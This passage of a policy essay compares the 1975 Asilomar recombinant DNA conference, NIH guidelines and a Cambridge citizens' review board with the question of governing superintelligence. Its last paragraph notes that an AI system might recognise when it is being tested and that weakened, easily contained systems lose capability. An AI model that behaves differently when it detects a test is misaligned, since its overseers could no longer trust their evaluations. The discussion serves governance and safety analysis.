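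About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments with recombinant DNA could resume. They had a plan to match the precautions to the estimated danger, but no proof that the work was safe. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen.

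Asilomar is an encouraging example for people who favour thresholds, since a partial and practical standard was enough to end the wait. It also shows the trouble with choosing judges, because most of the people who lifted the moratorium wanted to get on with their own experiments. The public had little say until the summer of 1976, when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at its universities for several months. A board of local residents questioned scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work proceed with additional precautions. A similar board might be a better measure of public support for superintelligence than an opinion poll.

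The comparison fails partly because the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its guidelines, while AI companies raise their own money and compete for customers. Biologists could also relax the rules gradually because they expected an early mistake to be small enough to learn from. The first serious mistake with a superintelligence might leave no chance to learn from it.

The biggest difference from AI is that biologists could use weakened bacteria. They lost little by doing so, because they wanted copies of a gene and didn't need a hardy microbe. AI companies want capability itself, so a system weak enough to contain easily would be much less useful to them. Biologists could also test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory without worrying that it might recognise the test.
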